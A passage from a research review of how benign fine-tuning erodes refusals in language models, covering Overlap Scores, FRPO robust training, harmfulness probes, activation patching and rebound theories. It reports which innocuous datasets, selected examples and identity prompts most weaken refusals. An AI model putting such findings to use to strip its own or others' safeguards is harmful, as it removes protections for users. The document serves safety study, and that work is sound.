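The researchers tested parts of the theory on two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. Their full Fisher matrices are far too large to compute, so the researchers treated each weight matrix separately and used random projection to compress its gradients to 4,096 numbers. The gradients came from 100 safe responses in BeaverTails. In every type of weight matrix, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the first condition requires.

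A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was certain. The steep fall among those eigenvalues is better evidence, but the researchers did not compare it with the pattern for a task unrelated to safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that the largest eigenvalue in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64 on refusals, compared with 27% on school science questions. By another estimate, about 8 directions mattered for refusals and 11 for science. Safety curvature seems more concentrated, although the same study found that further safety training reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers.

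To measure how far fine-tuning had moved a model along the sensitive directions, the researchers defined the *Overlap Score*. If Δ*W* is the change in one weight matrix and *R* is the random projection, then

$$\text{OS} = (R\,\Delta W)^{\top} F\,(R\,\Delta W)$$

with Δ*W* written out as a single list of numbers. Apart from the factor of one half and the compression, this is the formula for the expected damage. A weight change of 0.02 along a direction with an eigenvalue of 100 adds 0.04 to the score, while the same change along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 adds only 0.000004.

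The researchers fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA. SamSum is a dataset for training models to summarise conversations. The random samples from Alpaca and GSM8K each had 100 examples, and "Alpaca, selected" contains 100 harmless examples that He and colleagues chose because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, the average grades were 1.24 for Qwen and 1.11 for LLaMA.

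| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

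When training changed all the weights, the Overlap Score separated the more dangerous datasets from the less dangerous ones fairly well. The scores for bad financial and medical advice resembled those for openly harmful answers, while SamSum and the random samples scored much lower.

The exception matters most for benign fine-tuning. The researchers grouped the selected Alpaca examples with the bad advice as "seemingly benign", but only the Alpaca examples are harmless. The selected examples raised LLaMA's grade to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples, yet the Overlap Score did not clearly distinguish the selected examples from the benign datasets. The researchers suggest that this is because the random projection was too noisy or Alpaca is too varied. In Qwen, 100 ordinary mathematics problems raised the grade to 3.42, almost as high as the selected examples did. The score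 is therefore more useful for identifying harmful training data than for explaining why some harmless data does so much damage.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. The researchers suspect that LoRA adds new directions that change the model's main eigenvectors, so the original Fisher matrix no longer describes the model well. They also suggest that the score misses the effect of curvature on training's path. This second explanation is less convincing because the score uses the final weight change, which already includes any turns along the way.

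The score also cannot screen a dataset before training, because calculating it requires the finished weight change. It can only give a warning after training, before anyone tests the fine-tuned model on harmful requests. Testing the data would require an estimate of γ, which the researchers considered to need too much computation.

None of these experiments tested the fourth-power law. A high final score does not show whether the model moved towards the sensitive directions from the start or turned into them later. Distinguishing the two cases would require checking that the first updates were nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions, then recording the error on refusals at many points early in training. If the law holds, doubling the training time should multiply the added error by about 16. If the updates overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, it should multiply the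 error by about 4. A sudden collapse in the refusal rate would not distinguish the two cases, because the probability of a refusal can fall smoothly for some time before the model's answer changes.

### Training refusals to withstand later changes

If small changes to a model can undo its refusals, developers might make the refusals less sensitive before anyone fine-tunes it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, developed a method for this called FRPO (Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization). Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward *r* that a model π earns for its responses. FRPO raises the lowest average reward among all models *Q* near π:

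$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q:\ \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\,\le\,\rho}\ \text{average of } r \text{ under } Q$$

A *KL divergence* measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ, and ρ is the largest difference allowed, averaged over prompts. The method also keeps the usual penalty for moving far from the model's starting point. There is no need to search through all the nearby models, because the worst case has a mathematical solution. For a suitable value of τ, FRPO can instead maximise

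$$-\tau \log\left(\text{average of } e^{-r/\tau} \text{ under } \pi\right)$$

This gives extra weight to responses with low rewards. Suppose one model always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.9. With τ = 0.2, the first model still scores 0.9, but the second scores 0.45, because a small shift in its probabilities could make the bad response much more common. As τ grows, the two scores converge and FRPO becomes GRPO, a standard method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces the better ones.

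Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with both methods on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Their formula for the best τ divides the standard deviation of the rewards, which was about 0.07, by √(2ρ). They had found that most fine-tuning runs changed a model's outputs by a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token, and that larger changes ruined its helpfulness. With ρ in that range, τ falls between 0.09 and 0.35, and they used 0.2.

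They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and GSM8K. Models trained with FRPO kept more of their refusals than models trained with GRPO, and on GSM8K the difference was larger for Mistral. This was not because they learned less from the new data. After training on GSM8K, the FRPO version of Mistral solved 56.2% of the problems, up from 48.7%, and the GRPO version solved 55.5%, up from 48.4%. A Llama 3 model that had been trained to produce incoherent text instead of harmful answers withstood training on GSM8K better than the FRPO version of Qwen, but the FRPO model refused more after training on Alpaca.

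The effect also extends beyond refusals. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained copies of a mathematics model with GRPO and with FRPO at several values of τ, and then fine-tuned them all on 25,000 programming examples:

| Training in mathematics | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, τ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, τ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
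| FRPO, τ = 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| FRPO, τ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

The best value of τ was about ten times higher than for refusals, as the formula predicts, because the rewards varied about ten times as much.

These results show that the way a model first learns something can affect how easily later training undoes it, but not that curvature bends the path of fine-tuning. FRPO should also help if the path leads straight towards the sensitive directions. FRPO also trains for behaviour that withstands changes in output probabilities, whereas the Alignment Instability Condition concerns changes in weights. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) is closer to the theory because it favours weights where small changes in any direction do little harm. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, models trained with GRPO and SAM kept more of their safety reward than models trained with GRPO alone,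 but less than those trained with FRPO.

Looking for flat regions during the later fine-tuning has worked less reliably. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested a variant of SAM during training on Alpaca. With 100 examples, the variant reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 64% under ordinary fine-tuning to 33% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 75% to 63% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 5,000 examples, it made little difference. Qwen answered 60% with the variant and 58% without it, and Llama answered 69% with it and 71% without it. The variant flattens the error on the new task, which does not necessarily make refusals less sensitive to weight changes.

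Curvature can also guide repairs after fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, raise a fine-tuned model's error on harmful text while trying to keep its error on the new task low. They start with the gradient of the error on harmful text and multiply it by the inverse of the new task's curvature matrix:

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{task}}^{-1}\,\nabla E_{\text{harmful}}$$

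This method makes the update smaller in directions where the new task has high curvature than in flat ones. If two directions have the same gradient but curvatures of 100 and 1, the update moves 100 times as far along the flatter one. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers approximate the curvature matrix and change only the LoRA weights. They report fewer harmful responses with little or no loss of performance on the task.

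Bach and colleagues chose this method because fine-tuning seemed to leave the error on harmful text largely unchanged. They moved a Llama 3 model's weights along two directions and mapped the error at 400 points, before and after fine-tuning. They then compared the maps using a measure based on the correlation between their curvature patterns. By this measure, the map for harmful text changed by 1.5% and the map for Alpaca by 20.4%. This suggests that the sensitive directions may rotate less than the theory allows for, but two directions are a very small sample, and error on harmful text differs from error on refusals. A stable map also wouldn't rule out drift, because the training path can curve into sensitive directions even if those directions stay fixed.

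## The view that refusals are bypassed and not erased

A model that complies with a harmful request may still represent that request as harmful. Several researchers think this usually happens after benign fine-tuning. In their view, the model's internal activity still differs between a request for malware and a request for a recipe, but the later step that turns this difference into a refusal has weakened. Researchers cannot test this idea by measuring refusal rates, so the evidence comes mostly from *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input, such as its harmfulness, from the model's internal activity.

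### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template. A *chat template* wraps every request in special tokens, and the ones after the request mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model has processed the whole request at the request's last token, and it computes the first token of its answer at the template's last token.

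*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an online summary by the same researchers, reports that activations at the template's last token cluster by whether the model is about to accept or refuse the request, so harmful requests that it accepts cluster with harmless ones that it accepts. At the request's last token, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. Subtracting the average activations of harmless requests from those of harmful ones at this earlier token gives a *harmfulness direction*. Arditi and colleagues obtained their refusal direction in the same way, but from the tokens after the instruction.

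To show that the two directions do different things, the researchers followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is convincing because a direction that merely encouraged refusal should not produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word that a refusal direction might make more likely.

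Harmfulness also seems to be readable before any safety training. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their chat versions. Further training did not systematically make harmfulness easier to decode. In all 18 pairs, though, it increased how strongly the feed-forward (MLP) layers raised refusal words relative to compliant ones on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. The last quarter of the network contributed a median of 23% of the positive part of this effect in base models and 64% in chat models. Lee and colleagues likewise found that three base models separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions.

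If harmfulness is readable in models that never had safety training, the fact that it is still readable after fine-tuning is weak evidence of how much of a model's safety training is left. Safety training mainly adds the link from harmfulness to refusal.

### Frozen probes in 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues ran the largest test of benign fine-tuning. They fitted probes on eight chat models, then *froze* the probes, applying them unchanged after fine-tuning. Frozen probes test whether the information they detect is still there in the form it had in the original model, whereas probes refitted on each fine-tuned model would show only that it is still present in some form.

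The original models came from five families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned each with LoRA on five benign datasets, three times per dataset, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They made another 18 by training all the weights of two of the original models on three of the datasets. They trained the probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on 288 others of each kind.

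The main measure compares how far apart a probe's scores on the two kinds of request are, relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score on harmful} - \text{mean score on harmless}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}} \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

A retention of 1 means that the separation is as large as before fine-tuning. At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The activations at this token moved, often by about half the original distance between the two classes, but the separation that the probe measures remained.

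Median retention at the template's last token was 0.38 in the 84 models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, and 0.87 in the other 54. Across all the models, the rank correlation between retention and the rise in compliance was −0.87. Within single models, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.93.

Harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed where they were. In the models with weaker refusals, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. But the probe still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 98% of the time. Suppose the original average scores were 10 apart, with a standard deviation of 1. If the gap shrinks to 5.3 and the standard deviation grows to 1.3, the typical proportional changes here, retention falls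 to 0.41, but the two groups still hardly overlap.

The drift was also largest for the requests that the model answered. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the harmful requests that were answered after fine-tuning had a median score of 0.39, and the refused ones had a median of 0.62. The original model's scores for the same requests poorly predicted which ones would be answered, so the answered requests were not mainly borderline cases from the start. In one Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca, the score for a request for tools to scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, with a warning instead of its stock refusal.

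#### Which datasets weakened refusals

Three of the datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) contained general instructions with answers. In the seven main models, 54 of the 63 LoRA fine-tunes on these datasets raised harmful compliance by 10 points or more. The other two datasets each taught one task, GSM8K mathematics or MedQA medical questions, and only 3 of the 42 fine-tunes on them raised harmful compliance that much.

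All three exceptions were versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on GSM8K, and their harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. They also had the lowest retention of any LoRA fine-tune at the template's last token, between 0.20 and 0.23. The readout therefore follows the change in behaviour, even where predictions based on the dataset are wrong. But its values aren't comparable between models. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B had a retention of only 0.42 to 0.50, yet their compliance rose by less than 10 points. Qwen3-32B lost more of its refusals despite a higher retention of 0.57 to 0.76.

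#### Checks on the probes

Some change at the template's last token is unsurprising, since fine-tuning trains the model to produce particular answers and this is where each answer begins. Cao and colleagues therefore fitted a control probe for something unrelated to harm, whether a request was longer than the median for its class. These are the median retentions for several kinds of probe:

| Probe | Request token, refusals weakened | Request token, refusals kept | Template token, refusals weakened | Template token, refusals kept |
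|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, fitted anew | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen and nonlinear | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Harmfulness, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Request length, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Length also became harder to read at the template's last token, so part of the loss there is unrelated to safety. But the harmfulness probe's score fell more than the length probe's in fine-tunes that weakened refusals, and less in those that did not. In all eight models, the harmfulness probe scored lower on every fine-tune that weakened refusals than on any that did not. The same was true of the length probe in only two models.

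Rearrangement explains only part of the loss. When the researchers fitted a new linear probe on each model, retention was 0.67, so some of the separation at this token was gone even for a probe that could adapt to the new arrangement. "Bypassed" therefore slightly understates the loss.

The evidence that harmfulness remains detectable at the request's last token is also weaker than the main result suggests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which can differ in style as well as content. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and retention in the models with weakened refusals fell to 0.84. At the original threshold, the probe at the request's last token flagged only 27 to 51% of the new harmful requests. The contrast between the two tokens remains, but the conclusion that the model still recognises harmful requests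 is too broad.

Other studies find the same pattern after different kinds of fine-tuning. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that even training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its harmfulness signal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports that benign fine-tuning suppressed refusal in audio language models but preserved the detection of harm. According to Cao and colleagues, the paper also claims that fine-tuning overwrites both refusal and harm detection in text models, but Cao and colleagues' own measurements contradict this.

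### What a probe can show

A probe shows that information is available in a model, but even a clear signal of harmfulness might have no influence on the model's answers. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token and leave open whether the change at the template's last token causes the weaker refusals or only accompanies them.

The timing of the drop in retention fits a causal role. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final value of 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by 9 of an eventual 22 points. But a change in activations would also appear first if it were a side effect, because a refusal can become less likely for some time before the model's answer changes. Zhu and colleagues penalized movement along a safety direction during training, which kept refusals largely intact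 in two Qwen models. This is stronger evidence because they intervened on the activations, while Cao and colleagues only measured them.

A separate network can use the surviving signal to restore refusals. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a small network that runs beside a fine-tuned model, classifies each prompt and sends the harmful ones to a refusal. This reduced the share of harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1% without changing the fine-tuned weights. Whether harmfulness remains decodable therefore matters in practice. However, the added network provides its own link between harmfulness and refusal, so the result cannot show how much of the model's original link remains.

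### The case for a fault near the output

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes a more specific version of the bypass view. It describes safety training as teaching the model to route harmful requests to refusals, and attributes the loss of refusals to damage in the final layers, where the model finalizes its output. It presents this as an alternative to the gradient-conflict explanation.

#### Training on examples with little conflict

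If conflicting gradients were the whole explanation, choosing harmless examples without such conflict should protect refusals. The study used two published methods, from He and colleagues and from Guan and colleagues, to pick 100 Alpaca examples with low conflict. It then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the original, and two that had received extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, they answered 6.2%, 0% and 0% of harmful requests. Afterwards, the rates were:

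| Starting model | Random examples | Low conflict, He's method | Low conflict, Guan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Extra training, 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra training, 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The study also selected high-conflict examples. Its text describes the damage from all three kinds of subset as comparable but gives rates only for the low-conflict and random subsets.

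Some of the differences are too large to call "comparable". For the model with 256 extra examples, He's method reduced the share of harmful requests answered by almost 29 percentage points. Conflict seems to affect how much damage fine-tuning does, but avoiding the worst examples is not enough to prevent that damage.

This does not rule out overlap as the cause. He et al. rank examples by how closely their gradients resemble the gradient from harmful training data, so the lowest-ranked examples are only the least similar in Alpaca and may still push the model slightly towards harmful answers. Gradients also change during training. As the toy network showed, overlap can damage refusals before any conflict becomes measurable.

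#### Reading and replacing activations

To see how the output forms, the researchers used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives a score (a *logit*) for every possible next token. They compared the highest score among a set of refusal words with the highest among a set of compliant words, before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

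In the safety-trained Llama model, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and stayed ahead. This looks more like a refusal that was outweighed than one that was erased, though the evidence comes from reading activations and so has the same limits as a probe.

The study therefore turned to *activation patching*, which copies activations from one model into another as both process the same prompt. If *m* is the gap between the refusal and compliance scores at the output, the effect of patching layer ℓ into the fine-tuned model is

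$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{m_{\text{patched at } \ell} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{safety-trained}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

The patch closed more of the gap at deeper layers, and 96.9% of it at the last layer. Copying in the other direction removed the safety-trained model's preference for refusal. The researchers conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

That conclusion does not follow from the high number. The last layer's output already contains the effects of all earlier layers on the residual stream, and only the final output step comes after it. Copying this output into another model will therefore transfer almost any difference between the two models, wherever it arose. Lee and colleagues patched models damaged by harmful training and used the last layer's result as the ceiling for judging the other layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they reached half of that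 ceiling by layer 15 of 32, so the damaged model's upper layers could still turn healthy activations into refusals.

Cao and colleagues also found the change earlier. Their probes at the template's last token showed that the models that lost refusals began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through their layers. The largest loss was in the outputs of feed-forward layers, which fits Weng and colleagues' account of where refusals form. Late layers are probably important, but there is no good evidence that most of the damage occurs in the final one.

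### Whether safety training leaves refusals flat or sharp

*When Safety Routing Breaks* measured a hundredfold fall in curvature after extra safety training. On its own, that fall would seem to contradict the curvature theory, which relies on a few highly sensitive directions, but the curvature for refusals rose again in the last layer after training on 100 benign examples. It rose by a factor of 11.2 in the matrix that writes the feed-forward output. In a separate copy trained on school science questions, the curvature for those questions rose by a factor of only 1.2.

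Part of the conflict disappears once we separate the *relative spectrum*, which is how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions, from the *absolute scale*, which is how large the curvature is. Eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 have the same relative spectrum as 1, 0.01 and 0.01, with 98% of the total in the first direction, but the same movement does a hundred times less damage in the second case. Damage grows with the square of the distance, so the weights would have to move ten times as far to do equal damage.

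A model can therefore have a few dominant safety directions and still be flat along all of them. The study's evidence for dominant directions comes from the model before the extra safety training, while its evidence for flatness comes from comparing the model before and after that training. The flatness is evidence against the idea that refusals collapse because the safety-trained model starts out in a sharply curved region.

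The measurements have another problem. The Fisher information matrix averages over the answers the model itself would give, but the study used the *empirical Fisher*, which replaces those answers with fixed targets, here refusals. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, showed that the empirical Fisher does not generally measure curvature.

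A model with a single choice makes the difference clear. Let *p* be its probability of refusing, determined by one number *z* through the usual logistic function. The gradient of log *p* with respect to *z* is 1 − *p*, so the two quantities are

$$F = p(1-p) \qquad F_{\text{empirical}} = (1-p)^2$$

If safety training raises *p* from 0.9 to 0.99, the empirical value falls by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the true value falls by a factor of about 9, from 0.09 to 0.0099. If fine-tuning then lowers *p* to 0.967, the empirical value rises about elevenfold and the true value about threefold.

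Much of the reported flattening and sharpening could therefore reflect refusals becoming more and then less probable. The science questions would show a smaller change because the model's accuracy on them fell much less, from 90.9% to 77.4%. This does not explain why the measured curvature kept falling in the middle layers while it rose in the last ones. But the researchers measured the sharpening after refusals had already weakened, so it may be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

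### Recovery from a few refusals

A few training examples can restore refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 10 safety examples brought the share of harmful requests answered down to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%, then rose to about 99% after training on ten refusals. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example restored refusals even after harmful fine-tuning.

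Refusals may remain in a model after fine-tuning even when it stops refusing. Zheng and colleagues call it *spurious forgetting* when a model keeps what it knows but loses the ability to apply it to a task. Their best evidence comes from a model trained on invented biographies. It learned to answer questions about 100,000 fictitious people and was then trained on 20,000 new ones. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Retraining it on half of the old questions restored its accuracy on the other half to 96%, even at the end of training on the new people.

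Retraining a model on one person's birthday cannot teach it another person's, so any other birthdays it recovers must have survived. Refusals are different because they generalise. Ten refusals can teach a model to refuse thousands of other requests if it already represents those requests similarly, and harmfulness can be read from the representations of even base models. A model that had completely lost the link from harmfulness to refusal might therefore relearn it almost as quickly as a model that had kept it would recover its refusals.

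As with savings in small networks, fast relearning means little without a comparison. The natural control would be to train a model that never had safety training on the same ten refusals. If that model needed many more examples, that would be evidence of retained learning. The published studies of recovery discussed here report how few examples were enough but don't include this comparison. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested its repaired models on general knowledge and reading but did not report whether they had started to refuse harmless requests, which a model trained only on refusals might do.

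In the study, making each answer begin with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" also restored some refusals, without changing any weights. In Llama models fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, the share of harmful requests that the models answered fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

The phrase does not train the model, so the model must already have been able to continue a refusal. That ability may not come from safety training, however, because a refusal is also a likely continuation of an apology in ordinary text. The large difference between the two models is more informative, because both received the same phrase. More of the refusal behavior seems to have remained in the model with more safety training, although that model also had fewer refusals to recover.

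### Interference without erasure

None of this refutes interference. On the overlap account, training on one input changes the response to another, and that response can change even if the model represents the second input as it did before.

In the toy network with four hidden units, training the readout on the harmless request (1, 1, 0, 0) halved the refusal score of the harmful one, (1, 0, 1, 0), without changing the hidden activations. A probe that subtracts the second unit from the third gives 1 for the harmful request and −1 for the harmless one, before and after training. The probe would retain all its accuracy, even though overlap caused the entire drop in the refusal score.

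McCloskey and Cohen's network also still represented 1+4 and 2+4 differently after it had forgotten the ones facts, at least at the input layer, where each sum always had its own pattern. It had lost the learned mapping from sums to answers. Safety training likewise teaches a mapping from harmful requests to refusals, and the probe results suggest that benign fine-tuning changes this mapping. These results narrow the search for interference to the span between the request's last token and the start of the answer, but they don't show whether overlap causes it there.

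Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, demonstrate that overlap can hide old learning without erasing it. They studied facts, not refusals. In their simplest model, each fact has a *key*, a list of numbers that stands for its subject, made of a part μ that all facts share and a part *e* of its own:

$$\mathbf{k}_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\boldsymbol{\mu} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\mathbf{e}_i$$

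Both parts have length 1, and the individual parts are nearly orthogonal, so the dot product of any two keys is about α. When the network learns new facts, the hidden state **h** of every old fact therefore moves by roughly the same amount:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_{\text{new}}$$

Here δ is the error signal at the hidden layer, averaged over the new facts. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, their errors point in similar directions, and every old fact shifts towards that part. The network then gives wrong answers about the old facts, even though the differences between their hidden states barely change. If the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, the errors largely cancel and the sudden collapse does not occur.

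Palit and colleagues tested the idea in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Learning new facts sharply reduced its recall of old ones. Removing the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts paired invented people with random answers, recall also recovered as training continued, then declined more slowly and lastingly. When the new facts had a pattern that helped predict the answers, recall did not recover, because the shared shift remained useful.

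Benign fine-tuning may meet similar conditions. All requests in a chat share the same template, and nearly all the training answers comply, so the errors on those answers could push the start of every answer in the same direction. Compliance also stays useful throughout training, which would explain why refusals do not return by themselves. Lee and colleagues found a partly similar result after short harmful fine-tunes of the attention weights. In four models, removing the two largest directions of the update restored refusals, though in Llama-3.1-8B ordinary changes to the training made this repair less effective.

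A common shift only partly fits the evidence. It should move harmless requests as well, but Cao and colleagues found that only harmful ones moved along the probe's direction. Something must make the shift selective, perhaps because the model already complies with harmless requests and has less to change.

Each fact also drifted gradually away from its own answer, and removing the common shift could not repair this second kind of forgetting. If refusals behave the same way, they should become harder to restore as fine-tuning goes on. *When Safety Routing Breaks* used 50 safety examples to restore refusals after 5,000 benign examples and 10 after 100, which would fit this, but it does not report whether 10 would also have been enough after 5,000.

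## The view that fine-tuning returns a model towards its earlier behaviour

Palit and colleagues showed that new facts can push many old ones in the same direction. Some researchers think that a model losing its refusals also tends to move in one direction, back towards how it behaved before safety training. *Pretraining*, the first stage of training, uses far more text than any later stage, so they expect the behaviour it establishes to outlast the effects of later training.

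If this view is right, fine-tuning should move a model back towards its pretrained behaviour whether the new task is mathematics or cooking. Under the overlap account, the damage to refusals depends on the task. Cao and colleagues found that general instructions weakened refusals far more often than data for a single task did. This result fits the overlap account, but some tasks might also move a model towards its pretrained behaviour more slowly than others, so the amount of damage cannot settle the question.

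Each gradient descent update depends only on the current weights and examples, so the method has no built-in pull towards a model's old weights. Any tendency to return to earlier behaviour must come from traces that pretraining left in the current weights.

### Elasticity and the volume of training data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, named this tendency *elasticity*. Their argument starts from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because probable tokens need only short codes. They consider a model trained on a large dataset (pretraining), a much smaller one (alignment) and a still smaller one (later fine-tuning). As the third dataset grows, the model compresses the other two less well, and the smaller one suffers more:

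$$\frac{\text{rate of loss on alignment data}}{\text{rate of loss on pretraining data}} \sim \frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of alignment data}}$$

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, alignment should degrade on the order of 10,000 times faster. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring more. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness.

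The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. Real fine-tuning uses only the third, and McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot its sums only when it learned them in separate blocks. The theorem also implies that the fit to the pretraining data gets worse, though more slowly than the fit to the alignment data. This difference in speed does not necessarily mean that the model is returning to its earlier behaviour.

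Ji and colleagues tested two parts of elasticity. To test the first, *resistance*, they fine-tuned three Llama base models, saved a version after each third of the data, and collected answers from each version. In all 27 comparisons, training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower error than training the earlier version on the later one's answers. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the error was 0.167 when the third version was trained on the first's answers and 0.235 the other way round, but in two other comparisons the gap was below 0.001. The lower error may also arise because earlier versions write more predictable answers, which any model would fit with less error.

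The *rebound* experiments trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training lost their safety faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (3 trillion tokens instead of 2). But training on unsafe answers teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, so it would make any model less safe. A model that refuses firmly also makes larger errors on unsafe answers, and larger errors produce larger updates. The fast initial fall can therefore be explained without a tendency to return to earlier behaviour. The TinyLlama result fits the data-volume argument better, unless more pretraining helps a model learn anything new faster.

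### The rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a rebound from the training rule itself. Let *S* be the probability that a model gives an aligned response, such as refusing a harmful request. In the simplest case, the response is a single token. Let *q*⁺ be the model's probabilities for each token given that its response is aligned, *q*⁻ the same for responses that are not, and *p* the probabilities in the training data. If each token's score responds only to its own error, one training step changes *S* by approximately

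$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(q^+ - q^-)\cdot p}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_i (q^+_i)^2 + (1-S)\sum_j (q^-_j)^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

The driving force depends on whether the training data looks more like the model's aligned responses or its other responses. The rebound force depends on the model's current responses. Each sum of squares measures how narrow a set of responses is. It is 1 if the model always produces the same token and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely.

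Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with the same opening, and spreads its other responses evenly over ten openings. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89, which pushes the model away from refusing. If it also spread its refusals evenly over ten openings, the force would be only −0.08. In a model that rarely refuses, the positive term can be larger than the negative one, which pushes the model towards refusing, so the theory predicts that misaligned states are unstable too.

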